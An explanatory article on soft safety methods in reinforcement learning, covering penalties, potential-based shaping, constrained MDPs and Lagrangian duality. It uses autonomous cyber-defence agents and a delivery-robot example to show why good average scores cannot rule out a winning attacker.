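# Soft safety methods in reinforcement learning and why they cannot rule out a winning attack

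## What does it mean to make a learning agent safe softly, and what would rule out every attack?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Researchers have applied it to chess, video games, robots and energy management. Since the 1990s, some have also studied how to keep such programs from doing damage, a field called safe reinforcement learning. Most of its methods are soft, meaning that the designer penalises unsafe behaviour or keeps its average amount under a limit, but leaves every action available. Agents trained this way often do little harm, but we still need to ask whether an opponent who sets out to cause harm could find a way, and what evidence would prove that no such way exists.

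### The parts of the problem

A program that defends a computer network is a good example because its job is to face an opponent. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a "blue" agent defends a network of hosts (individual machines), a "red" agent plays the intruder, and "green" agents may stand in for ordinary users. The most used test environments are the CAGE challenges, a series of simulated contests. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the fourth, CAGE 4, in which the intruder starts in a contractor's network and a green user occasionally falls for a phishing message, letting the intruder onto another machine.

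The state is the full condition of the network at one moment, including which hosts the intruder controls and which services are running. The defender rarely sees all of it. Instead, it receives an observation, which in the simplest case is one bit per host showing whether an alarm has gone off. An action might be scanning a host, blocking traffic or restoring a machine from a clean copy. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on its observations. It often gives probabilities over actions instead of a single choice. After each action a, the network moves from its old state s to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This setup is called a Markov decision process. One run is called an episode, and in CAGE 4 it lasts 500 steps.

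Then come the numbers. Hicks and colleagues give a typical set of rewards: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host, +0.1 for leaving the network alone. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose two invented episodes each last five steps under those rewards, without discounting. In the first, the intruder takes a host at step two while the defender does nothing, the defender restores the host at step three, and the other steps are quiet. The return is 0.1 − 1.9 − 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −2.6. In the second, nobody breaks in, but the defender restores three healthy hosts, for a return of −3 + 0.2 = −2.8. The episode with the break-in has the better return. This need not be a mistake, because restoring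 a machine takes it out of service and the reward designer has to weigh that, but it means we can't read a return as a count of harm. Scores in real benchmarks also mix harm with restore penalties considerably. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) broke down the score of KEEP, one of the two defenders that other researchers compare theirs with, and found that 41.4% of its lost points were penalties for restore commands.

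Many designers therefore keep a second number, called the cost, which counts only unsafe events. In the invented pair of episodes, the first has a cost of 1 and the second has a cost of 0.

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Almost all the evidence that one could work comes from simulators and small test networks.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard

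Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field by the strength of the safety claim that a method supports: soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, attach formulas to the same three levels. Write C for the total cost of an episode, here simply the number of unsafe steps. The levels then come to roughly this:

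- Soft: the designer subtracts a penalty for unsafe steps from the reward, or asks that the average stay under a budget, E[C] ≤ d.
- Probabilistic: an episode is free of unsafe steps with high probability, Pr(C = 0) ≥ 1 − δ, for some small δ.
- Hard: C = 0 in every episode that can occur.

A limit on average cost is a weak safety guarantee because it doesn't restrict how unsafe steps are spread across episodes. With a budget of d = 1, a defender meets the limit whether it has one unsafe step in each of a hundred episodes, or none in ninety-nine and a hundred in the last. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) explain in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that a limit on expected cost is weaker than safety at every step, and that it also differs from a limit on the probability of leaving the safe states.

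People do sometimes treat a good average score as evidence that an attack never succeeds. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a winning entry in an earlier CAGE challenge. Against one of the test attackers, the defender averaged −8.09 over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. The defender loses 10 points for every step an intruder spends on the operational server, and the paper infers that on average the intruder never reaches that server. But the total loss over the 1,000 episodes was 8,090 points, which equals the penalty for 809 steps with an intruder on the server. Probably nothing like that happened, but the average does not rule it out.

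A soft constraint with a tiny budget can also give a probabilistic guarantee. When C counts unsafe steps, the chance of at least one such step is at most E[C], so a budget of 0.01 also caps the chance of an unsafe episode at 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable choice of cost can make the soft constraint imply the probabilistic one, though the two are not equivalent. The probabilistic constraint in that paper covers the whole episode, while the formula in Brunke and colleagues applies at each step. If steps were independent, a defender that was safe with probability 0.999 at each step would get through a 500-step CAGE 4 episode without an unsafe step only about 61% of the time.

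Krasowski and colleagues give the main reason for settling for soft safety: soft methods need no explicit model of the agent's dynamics or environment, because the agent learns about safety from experience. A hard guarantee needs such a model, and the model must cover every safety-relevant behavior the real system might show. Brunke and colleagues add that a guarantee can only follow from the assumptions made in the formal problem. Those assumptions are hard to write down for a computer network. Hicks and colleagues point out that the disk of a single workstation can hold a terabyte of state. A designer who could never write out P(s′ | s, a) for such a system can still set a penalty for a compromised host.

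A soft method leaves the learner free to try anything, so the learner will usually do unsafe things early on. For this reason, network defenders train in simulators. A simulator is also a model, but the learner only draws samples from it, so the designer doesn't need a model that can be analyzed exhaustively.

Kushwaha and Biron give sensible advice on when to use hard or soft safety. Hard safety suits cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car crash, while soft safety suits training in simulation, preferences that are not physical limits, and mistakes from which the system can recover. They sort violations by severity but do not consider whether someone is trying to cause them.

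### Where the attacker comes in

The formulas so far have no separate symbol for the intruder. Hicks and colleagues treat everything except the blue agent as environment, so the intruder's behavior is part of P. Once the simulator fixes that behavior, the defender faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and an "expected" return or cost is an average over that particular intruder's random choices. A different intruder changes P, so every average has to be recomputed.

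An attacker strategy is a complete rule for what the attacker does in every situation it may meet. The standard attacker in CAGE 4, for example, follows a small table of probabilities. When it has ordinary user access to a host and has not yet scanned that part of the network, it tries for full control half the time and looks for more machines the other half. Rice and colleagues wrote a second table by hand and called it Wrecker. Wrecker can take the same actions, but it goes for full control faster, returns more often to hosts it already holds, and spends more of its time there doing damage. With the network and defenders unchanged, KEEP's average score fell from about −187 points an episode against the standard attacker to about −1,116 against Wrecker. The score of the other reference defender, H-MARL Expert, fell from −136 to −843.

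A threat model is the set of attacker strategies that a safety claim covers, and its author has to specify the limits of that set. For example, the threat model in *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) includes every intruder strategy that selects at most two destructive actions.

An adversary distribution is much smaller, covering only the particular mix of attackers that a defender meets in training or testing. In the contest that *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* describes, the mix was three scripted attackers at three episode lengths, and the final score was the average over the nine combinations. One of the attackers, SleepAgent, does nothing, so the winner's perfect zeros against it make up a third of the scores in that average. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that a defender was not told which of the three it was facing. Its designers knew the candidates,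 however, and the winners of the first edition trained one policy against each of the two active attackers and another to choose between them. This is a good way to win the contest, but how the same defender would do against a fourth attacker is unknown.

### Three claims that sound alike

People tend to conflate three statements when they call a defender safe. Let π be a policy, σ an attacker strategy and Σ the threat model.

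| Name | With quantifiers | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Test claim | For this π and the tested σ₁, …, σₙ: the average result of π is good | This policy did well against these attackers |
| Policy claim | For this π, for all σ in Σ: play between π and σ never reaches an unsafe state | This policy is safe against every attacker in the threat model |
| Existence claim | There is a π such that, for all σ in Σ: play between π and σ never reaches an unsafe state | Some safe defence exists |

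Unlike the other claims, the test claim covers a list of attackers instead of a whole set, and it uses an average instead of "never". One could relax "never" to "with probability at least 1 − δ" in the other rows, but those claims would still have to hold for all σ in Σ, which is the hard part.

If the policy claim is true, so is the existence claim, because π itself is the safe defence. The converse does not hold, because a safe defence may exist among all possible policies even if the trained network is not safe.

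The phrase "winning attacker strategy" has two corresponding meanings. It can mean a strategy that beats one given policy, which makes the policy claim false for that policy, though a better defender might still succeed. It can also mean a strategy that beats every possible defence, in which case the existence claim is false and retraining will not help.

In June 2026, Hsain and Almuhammadi, two computer scientists at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, observed that work on learned network defence in the CAGE line enforces safety by soft methods: reward shaping (extra rewards and penalties that steer the learner), constrained optimisation, and Lagrangian penalties, in which training adjusts how heavily it penalises harm. Researchers then report how well the agent does against a fixed adversary distribution. Hsain and Almuhammadi write that such success "cannot prove the absence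 of a winning attacker strategy". They explain in their introduction that "a policy that survives one adversary may fail against another".

A softly trained defender might be safe against every attacker in the threat model, by luck or because the problem is easy. Hsain and Almuhammadi don't deny this, but they argue that a good test record would not prove it. The same would be true of a defender built by any other method if test results were the only evidence. Likewise, if every defender so far has failed, the network may be impossible to defend, or the training may have been poor. They remark that "no amount of training establishes that a configuration is indefensible".

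### A small game

We can check such statements by hand in a toy safety game, a model in which two players take turns and the defender wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. Hsain and Almuhammadi model a network of five hosts as a safety game. The toy game has five positions, and play starts at a1.

| Position | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Attacker | to d1 or d2 |
| a2 | Attacker | to d2 or U |
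| d1 | Defender | to a1 or a2 |
| d2 | Defender | to a1 only |
| U | Nobody | play stays here and the defender has lost |

Both players see the current position. One play might begin a1, d2, a1, d1 and continue forever. For example, U could be the moment when the intruder has both the database and its backup.

An attacker strategy specifies a move at a1 and at a2. There are two options at each, so an attacker that doesn't randomize or use memory has four possible strategies. The defender has a choice only at d1, so its policy is a rule for choosing there. A learned policy would typically choose a2 with probability p and a1 with probability 1 − p.

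For a given p, the test claim is about how a defender using p fared against the attackers the tester picked. The policy claim is that no attacker ever brings play to U against this p, including attackers who randomize their moves or remember earlier ones. The existence claim is that at least one rule for d1 has that property.

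## How do penalties and reward shaping steer an agent away from harm?

The simplest soft method is the penalty. If a step brings reward r and cost c, the agent trains on

r′ = r − βc

where β, the penalty weight, is a number that the designer picks. Without discounting, the agent then looks for the policy with the highest E[G] − βE[C], its expected return less β times its expected cost. Any standard learning algorithm can do this, because r′ is a reward like any other.

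### A shortcut and a detour

A delivery robot, for example, might have two routes. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 per trip, but 5% of trips on it include a crash. The detour earns 8 and has never had a crash. If each crash subtracts a penalty of β, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.05β per trip on average.

| β | Shortcut | Detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Shortcut |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | Shortcut |
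| 40 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 100 | 5 | 8 | Detour |

The agent changes route at β = 40, and any higher penalty keeps it on the detour.

This works so well because the detour never ends in a crash. Suppose 1% of detours did. The agent would switch to the detour at β = 50 and stop making deliveries at β = 800, where the detour would be worth 0, the same as staying at home. Between those values, it would crash on 1% of its trips. Raising β can change the agent's policy, but it doesn't make the detour safer.

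The agent estimates these percentages from its own trips, so "has never had a crash" only describes what happened in training. Suppose an attacker can cause a crash on the detour, say by blocking a blind corner just as the robot arrives, but never did so while the agent was learning. The estimated crash frequency is zero, so the estimated value of the detour is 8 − β × 0 = 8, and no penalty deters the agent, whether β is 40 or 4 million. Raising β makes the agent prefer the detour more strongly, because it lowers the estimated value of the shortcut. If the attacker strikes on every trip, the detour is really worth 8 − β. At β = 100 that is −92, while the shortcut would have brought 5.

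The obvious remedy is to train the agent against an attacker. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) did this on a six-by-six board in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*. Their agent lost 1 point per step, gained 100 for reaching the goal in the far corner and lost 100 for colliding with an adversary moving around the board. After 2,000 episodes, an agent that could see the neighbouring cells never collided with an adversary patrolling five cells near the goal, and it collided in 7% of episodes with one patrolling three cells. Against an adversary that was itself learning to cause collisions, the rate was 41%. The penalty was the same in all three cases. A patrol repeats itself, so the agent can learn where the danger is, but the learning adversary came to predict the agent's moves.

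### Hints that cancel out

Penalties are one kind of reward shaping. In general the designer adds some extra term F to the reward, and a careless choice of F can change which policy is best. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form that cannot. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential at every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

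Over an episode of n steps that visits s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted extra payments add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The last potential is zero if the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode can end. In a run without end, its term shrinks toward zero with γⁿ. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy with shaping is also the best one without it.

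Suppose the starting point on the robot's map has potential 5, the entrance to the shortcut 0, the entrance to the detour 9 and the destination 0, with no discounting. Turning into the shortcut adds −5 to the reward, and the rest of that route adds 0. Turning into the detour adds +4, and the rest of that route adds −9. Both routes total −5, so the agent still switches to the detour at β = 40, although the immediate signal at the first turn may help it learn much faster. With β = 20, an agent that trains for long enough will settle on the shortcut despite the crashes.

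Giving the crashed state a potential of −100 breaks the cancellation, because an episode that ends in a crash then keeps the −100 as a penalty.

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping against their learning adversary. A potential based on the distance to the goal lowered the collision rate to 5%. A potential based on how often the agent had avoided collisions in each cell lowered it only to 30%, probably because the adversary kept moving and a cell's past record was a poor guide. The drop to 5% shows that distance shaping improved what the agent learned in 2,000 episodes, but it isn't evidence that shaping makes a safer policy optimal. The 1999 result that shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply here either, because the problem changes as the adversary learns. The researchers then ran a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in a model,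 on the trained agents. The agent with distance shaping had a 10% chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps, the others had no chance, and the researchers judged none of them safe.

### When a large enough penalty provably works

Penalties change the optimal policy, and designers mostly set them by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when some finite penalty is certain to be enough to steer the agent away from harm.

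Their analysis first identifies the states in which the agent has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing, like a car heading for a cliff too fast to stop. The states from which the agent can avoid failure forever form what control theorists call the viability kernel. The agent starts inside the kernel and receives a penalty p if it ever fails. The theorem's other main condition is that once outside the kernel, the agent fails within some fixed number of steps T, whatever it does. Then there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every p above it, every optimal policy avoids failure forever and achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy.

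The proof compares staying in with stepping out. An agent that stays inside the kernel never pays p, so its prospects there don't depend on p at all. An agent that leaves must pay within T steps, and discounting shrinks the payment to no less than γᵀp (γ to the power T). A large enough p therefore outweighs anything the agent could pick up on the way down. For systems that move in discrete steps the paper gives the threshold

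p* = [ R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

Here R is the highest reward available in a doomed state, r_out is the highest reward for any step that does not lead into the kernel, r_in is the lowest reward for a step that does, and V_min is the best safe policy's lowest value anywhere in the kernel. The true minimum penalty may be lower. A designer will rarely know these quantities, but the formula shows what raises the required penalty, especially the division by γᵀ. If failure takes 50 steps, that division multiplies the bracket by about 1.7 when γ = 0.99 and by about 194 when γ = 0.9.

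Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 point per unit of time on the shelf, gains 1 point per unit while falling off it, and gets nothing once it reaches the far end, where it may rest. Suppose crossing the shelf takes five units of time and rewards lose about 63% of their weight with each unit of delay. Their formula for this case gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time, and about 295 if it takes five. The fall is no more harmful in the second case, but the penalty comes later.

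With a penalty below the threshold, an agent may prefer doomed states to safe ones. In a simulation of a satellite that must neither hit the planet nor drift out of radio range, the same researchers gave 1 point for being near the right altitude, at any speed. A satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect those points, and it took a penalty of 111 to make every optimal action safe. When they instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the required penalty was 136. A reward of 1 point for resting at the target and 0 everywhere else required only a penalty above zero. A designer who adds rewards to speed up learning, without using the cancelling form of Ng, Harada and Russell, may therefore also need a much larger penalty.

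The theorem sets no upper limit on p, but p is limited in practice because a very large penalty can make the numerical problem unstable and discourage the learner from exploring.

The theorem's assumptions matter more for a defender than for a satellite. It assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that each action in each state has exactly one outcome. It also covers only exactly optimal policies, which training a neural network rarely produces. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty suffices for networks, because a network's estimates for safe and unsafe states are not independent. A large penalty outside the kernel can therefore also distort the values inside it.

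The equations also don't include an opponent. If one adds a single predictable attacker to the dynamics, the theorem covers only that attacker, since another could change the kernel, T and p*. The researchers expect their result to extend to outside disturbances if one replaces the kernel with the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does. They don't prove this, and they warn that the set may be empty, in which case they expect penalties to harm performance.

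### Policies that keep some randomness

Many popular algorithms reward the agent for acting randomly, mainly because this helps it explore. They add α times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions, and α is called the temperature. The optimal policy then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value, including later entropy bonuses.

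A softmax policy gives every action some probability, because an exponential is never zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) therefore concludes that no finite penalty makes such a policy exactly safe. If a state has one safe and one unsafe action, and the penalty has pushed the unsafe one 10 points below the safe one, an agent with a temperature of 1 still picks the unsafe action about once in 22,000 choices. If it faced that choice at each of 500 steps, it would pick the unsafe action at least once in about 2% of episodes.

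Two weaker results still hold. By raising the penalty, a designer can push the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level and bring the policy as close as desired to the best one that uses only safe actions. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's mode, which always takes the most probable action, is also fully safe. This is useful because developers often turn off the randomness after training and run the mode. However, a higher temperature requires a larger penalty, because a high enough temperature overwhelms any fixed one.

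The setting is again deterministic, with finitely many states and actions and an exactly optimal policy. The 2025 paper's experiments go beyond this setting and test whether randomness in training makes the mode more robust afterwards. An agent with an entropy bonus tends to keep away from places where few actions are safe, because a safe policy has little room for randomness there. In one test, a simulated pendulum earned reward for leaning towards 40°, an angle its motor could not hold, and received a penalty of 90 for passing 90°. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances to their actions. A simulated hopping robot with a penalty of 500 also withstood more noise at higher temperatures, but its gait was slower, and in some training runs it learned to stand still.

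This is decent evidence of robustness to noise. An attacker who chooses the worst push at the worst moment is a harder test than random pushes, and Massiani and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee. They point out that methods that aim for such a guarantee usually train against an adversary.

### What a single number per step leaves out

Some safety requirements apply to the whole course of events, such as "never enter the trap" or "keep returning to the charger forever". Computer scientists write these requirements in a formal language called temporal logic. A natural approach is to reward each step that makes progress towards the requirement and penalise each step that counts against it.

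*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) shows how rewarding each step of progress can favor an unreliable policy over a reliable one. Suppose the reliable policy makes progress every tenth step and always meets the requirement, while the unreliable one makes progress at every step in half of all runs and fails entirely in the other half. With 1 point for each step of progress, the reliable policy averages 0.1 per step and the unreliable one averages 0.5.

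Penalties don't always keep an agent away from harm. In one example, an agent on a grid of four cells must settle permanently in one of two resting cells without ever entering a forbidden cell. From the start, the action "go" leads to one of the resting cells at random, so going once and then resting always succeeds. An earlier method gave each resting cell its own reward function and penalties, and trained the agent on one of these functions. An agent that lands in the other resting cell then does best to go again, which may take it back to the start or into the forbidden cell. If both outcomes of each move are equally likely, the agent succeeds two times in three and otherwise ends up in the forbidden cell, however large the penalty.

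*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Hahn's group for the claim that reward design cannot capture temporal-logic constraints in general, and instead uses shields, which are filters that block risky actions. The claim is somewhat too broad, because Hahn and colleagues also present a reward that works. They add an end state to the model, let every step of progress lead there with a small probability, and reward the agent only for reaching it. If that probability is small enough, the policy with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the constraint.

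*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows more exactly when rewards can enforce a requirement, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the reward for a step depends only on that step, and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. A car that visits the station once and then stays at home forever has the same average as a car that never leaves home, because both averages equal the reward for staying at home. No choice of rewards can therefore make every optimal policy meet the requirement. Rewards can enforce it if they also depend on a small memory, here a counter of visits, and the paper proves that finite memory is enough for every requirement of this type.

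The same paper notes that no general translation from temporal logic to discounted rewards exists, even for plain safety. This is consistent with the finite-penalty theorem, which uses discounted rewards, because a general translation has to work without knowledge of the transition probabilities, whereas p* depends on the dynamics through T. Each system that meets the theorem's conditions can have a sufficient penalty even if no single penalty is sufficient for all of them. Discounting also reduces the weight of late harm. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 at step 500 is worth less than 0.7 when discounted to the start of the episode.

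A penalty can also fail to represent a limit on harm. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot accepts crashes on up to 2% of trips and wants the highest pay within that limit. The best policy takes the shortcut on 40% of trips, for an average pay of 8.8. If q is the share of trips on the shortcut, the owner prefers higher values of q up to 0.4 but ranks values above it much lower. The penalised reward is 8 + q(2 − 0.05β), which is linear in q, so it can rise, fall or stay flat as q increases, but it can't peak at 0.4.

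Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if any reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies as the designer wants, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too, so a more complex formula would not help. They deduce that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express "maximise this while keeping that above a threshold", except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold anyway.

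Their standard is demanding because the reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly. If the designer cares only about which policy ranks first, then for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes it the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. That seems right for safety, since people will actually use an imperfect policy. The robot's 40% mixture fails even the easier standard because it randomises.

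*Safe Value Functions* makes the same point about budgets and explains that the zero-harm case is easier because the agent can restrict itself to the viability kernel and maximise reward there. With a budget above zero, the right penalty is the one at which the safe and risky choices score the same. For the delivery robot that penalty is β = 40, where every value of q scores exactly 8, from no crashes to crashes on 5% of trips. Even an algorithm that automatically tunes β to 40 needs something besides the penalised reward to keep the robot within its 2% crash budget.

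## How do constrained optimisation and Lagrange multipliers work, and what do their theorems promise?

The owner of the delivery robot knows the acceptable crash rate, 2% of trips, but not which penalty will produce it. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets the owner state the limit directly. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP adds a cost and a budget d to an ordinary decision process:

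maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of the policy π, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost. In many theorems, the cost is discounted like the reward. A problem can have several costs with a budget for each, but one cost is enough to show how the method works.

Most algorithms for CMDPs still use a penalty, but they adjust it during training. The adjustable penalty is the Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as a price on each unit of cost. It appears in a formula called the Lagrangian:

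L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this is the penalised objective from the previous section with β = λ, plus the constant λd.

### Adjusting the price

The usual algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost per episode.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

With a budget of 25, a measured cost of 40 and η = 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. If the next batch of episodes has an average cost of 20, λ falls by 0.05. The update takes the maximum with zero because a negative λ would reward the agent for doing harm. Optimisation researchers call the policy the primal variable and λ the dual variable, so this is a primal-dual method.

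The delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for the shortcut, where it crashes on 5% of trips, and 8 for the detour, where it never crashes. Suppose λ is 39.95, η is 10, and the agent finds the best route in every round.

| Round | λ | Best route | Crash rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.95 | Shortcut | 5% | +0.3 |
| 2 | 40.25 | Detour | 0% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 40.05 | Detour | 0% | −0.2 |
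| 4 | 39.85 | Shortcut | 5% | +0.3 |
| 5 | 40.15 | Detour | 0% | −0.2 |

After round 5, λ is back at 39.95 and the cycle starts again. The robot takes the shortcut in two rounds out of five, so over the whole cycle it crashes on 2% of trips and earns 8.8 on average, which is the best possible result within the limit. But its policy never has a 2% crash rate in any single round, and in the two shortcut rounds it crashes on 5% of trips, two and a half times the limit.

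### Why a right price exists

For each λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. D(λ) is never lower than the best return within the budget, because a policy that respects the budget has J_c − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its return. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this upper bound. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best return within the budget.

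For the robot, D(λ) is 10 − 0.03λ up to λ = 40 and 8 + 0.02λ beyond it. Its minimum is 8.8, at λ = 40. This equals the highest reward within the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for CMDPs in general under two main conditions. The rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must keep its cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The robot's detour meets Slater's condition because its cost of 0% is below the 2% budget.

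The result is not obvious, because the return is a complicated function of the policy and duality gaps are common in such problems. The proof replaces the policy with its occupation measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any mixture of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by a single policy. Mixing a safe policy with a risky one therefore produces every trade-off on the straight line between them, so the best return, drawn as a function of the budget, never curves upwards, which is enough to close the gap. For the robot, the best pay with a crash budget b is 8 + 40b, up to b = 5%. The slope of 40 is the right multiplier, and it means that allowing one more percentage point of crashes, within that range, would raise the best pay by 0.4.

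The theorem assumes the designer can choose any policy, but a neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match every policy to within a total difference of ε in action probabilities at each state, the resulting loss is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε is multiplied by 100 and by the constant, which grows with the Lagrange multiplier. They add that most networks in use don't meet even this condition, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance.

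Their algorithm also needs a learner that nearly maximises the Lagrangian for every λ. They test this on a grid where the shortest way to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, and the agent must stay off that bridge with 99% probability. When an exact path-finding program does the maximisation, the gap almost disappears. With a single learning step per round, the gap shrinks more slowly and should only come close to zero. The agent ends up using the safe bridge in both cases. When the researchers force neighbouring squares to share one action rule, the gap grows, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learns a successful route.

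The theorem doesn't cover a budget of zero, because no policy can have a cost strictly below zero when cost is a count of unsafe events. With finitely many states and actions, one can still get a zero duality gap, because the problem is then a linear program, and duality for linear programs doesn't need Slater's condition. But when d = 0, the difference J_c − d is never negative, so the update rule raises λ after every measured accident and never lowers it.

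### The optimum spends the budget

At the optimum of a CMDP with zero gap, the multiplier and the unspent budget satisfy

λ*(d − J_c(π*)) = 0

This condition is called complementary slackness. Either λ* is zero, which means the limit doesn't reduce the reward, or the best policy reaches the limit exactly. Suppose the robot crashed on only 1% of trips. It could take the shortcut a little more often, earn more reward and still be within its limit, so its policy wasn't optimal.

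When reducing harm also reduces reward, optimisation pushes harm up to the limit d, rather than keeping it well below d as a designer may expect. A network defender with a limit of 25 should end up causing about 25 units of harm per episode, even if it could have cut that to 5 for a tiny loss of reward. A designer who would prefer 5 has to set d to 5.

### A price that keeps moving

A smaller step size would narrow the robot's cycle around λ = 40 but wouldn't end it. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why. A problem without constraints always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but the optimal policy of a CMDP often has to. At the right multiplier, both kinds of policy maximise the Lagrangian, so maximising it doesn't favour the one that stays within the limit.

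Their example has three rooms. From the middle room, the agent must go to the left or the right room, and from a side room it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves this, with exactly a third of the time in each room. A Lagrangian replaces the two requirements with a fixed weight on time in each side room, while time in the middle has weight 1. If both side weights are below 1, the agent returns to the middle whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the side rooms. If one side weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that room forever. If both equal 1, every policy has the same score, so no fixed weights single out the solution.

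Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes both the state and λ as inputs, and they keep updating λ after training, while the agent works. The agent then switches between policies as the robot does in the table. The researchers prove that, under Slater's condition and with bounded rewards and unbiased measurements, the long-run averages meet every limit with probability one, and the average reward is within a small distance of the optimum, proportional to η. The probability-one guarantee covers the average over an endless run, so the agent can still exceed a limit on a given day. The multiplier also depends on past performance. In a version with a cost budget, λ would fall during a quiet period and the agent would accept more risk, which a patient intruder might exploit.

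Without a running multiplier, someone has to decide which policy to use. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for primal-dual methods cover a mixture of all the policies from training. Using the mixture means storing every policy and drawing one at random. For the robot, that means a 40% chance of drawing a policy with a 5% crash rate. The mixture satisfies the limit on average, but the drawn policy may far exceed it. In practice, developers use the final policy instead, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

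A guarantee for the final policy is called last-iterate convergence, and Lu and colleagues obtain one by adding a term to the Lagrangian that grows with the square of the violation. Its weight is another number β, unrelated to the penalty weight of the previous section. In terms of cost, the new objective is

J_r(π) − (β/2) · max(0, J_c(π) − d + λ/β)² + λ²/(2β)

With λ = 40, the ordinary Lagrangian of the delivery robot is 8.8 for every mixture of routes. With the squared term added and β = 1,000, the objective is 8.6 for the detour alone, 8.35 for the shortcut alone, and 8.8 for taking the shortcut on 40% of trips, so the right policy now scores highest instead of tying with the others. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that no per-step reward can express such a limit, because the new objective squares an average over whole episodes and so is no longer a sum of rewards.

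Lu and colleagues prove that, for tabular and log-linear policies, the final policy comes within any chosen error of both the best return and the budget. Tabular policies store a separate probability for each state and action, while log-linear policies compute those probabilities from a weighted sum of features. The bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows as one over the sixth power of the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. For neural networks they report only experiments, in which the method does about as well as established ones.

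### Delay and overshoot

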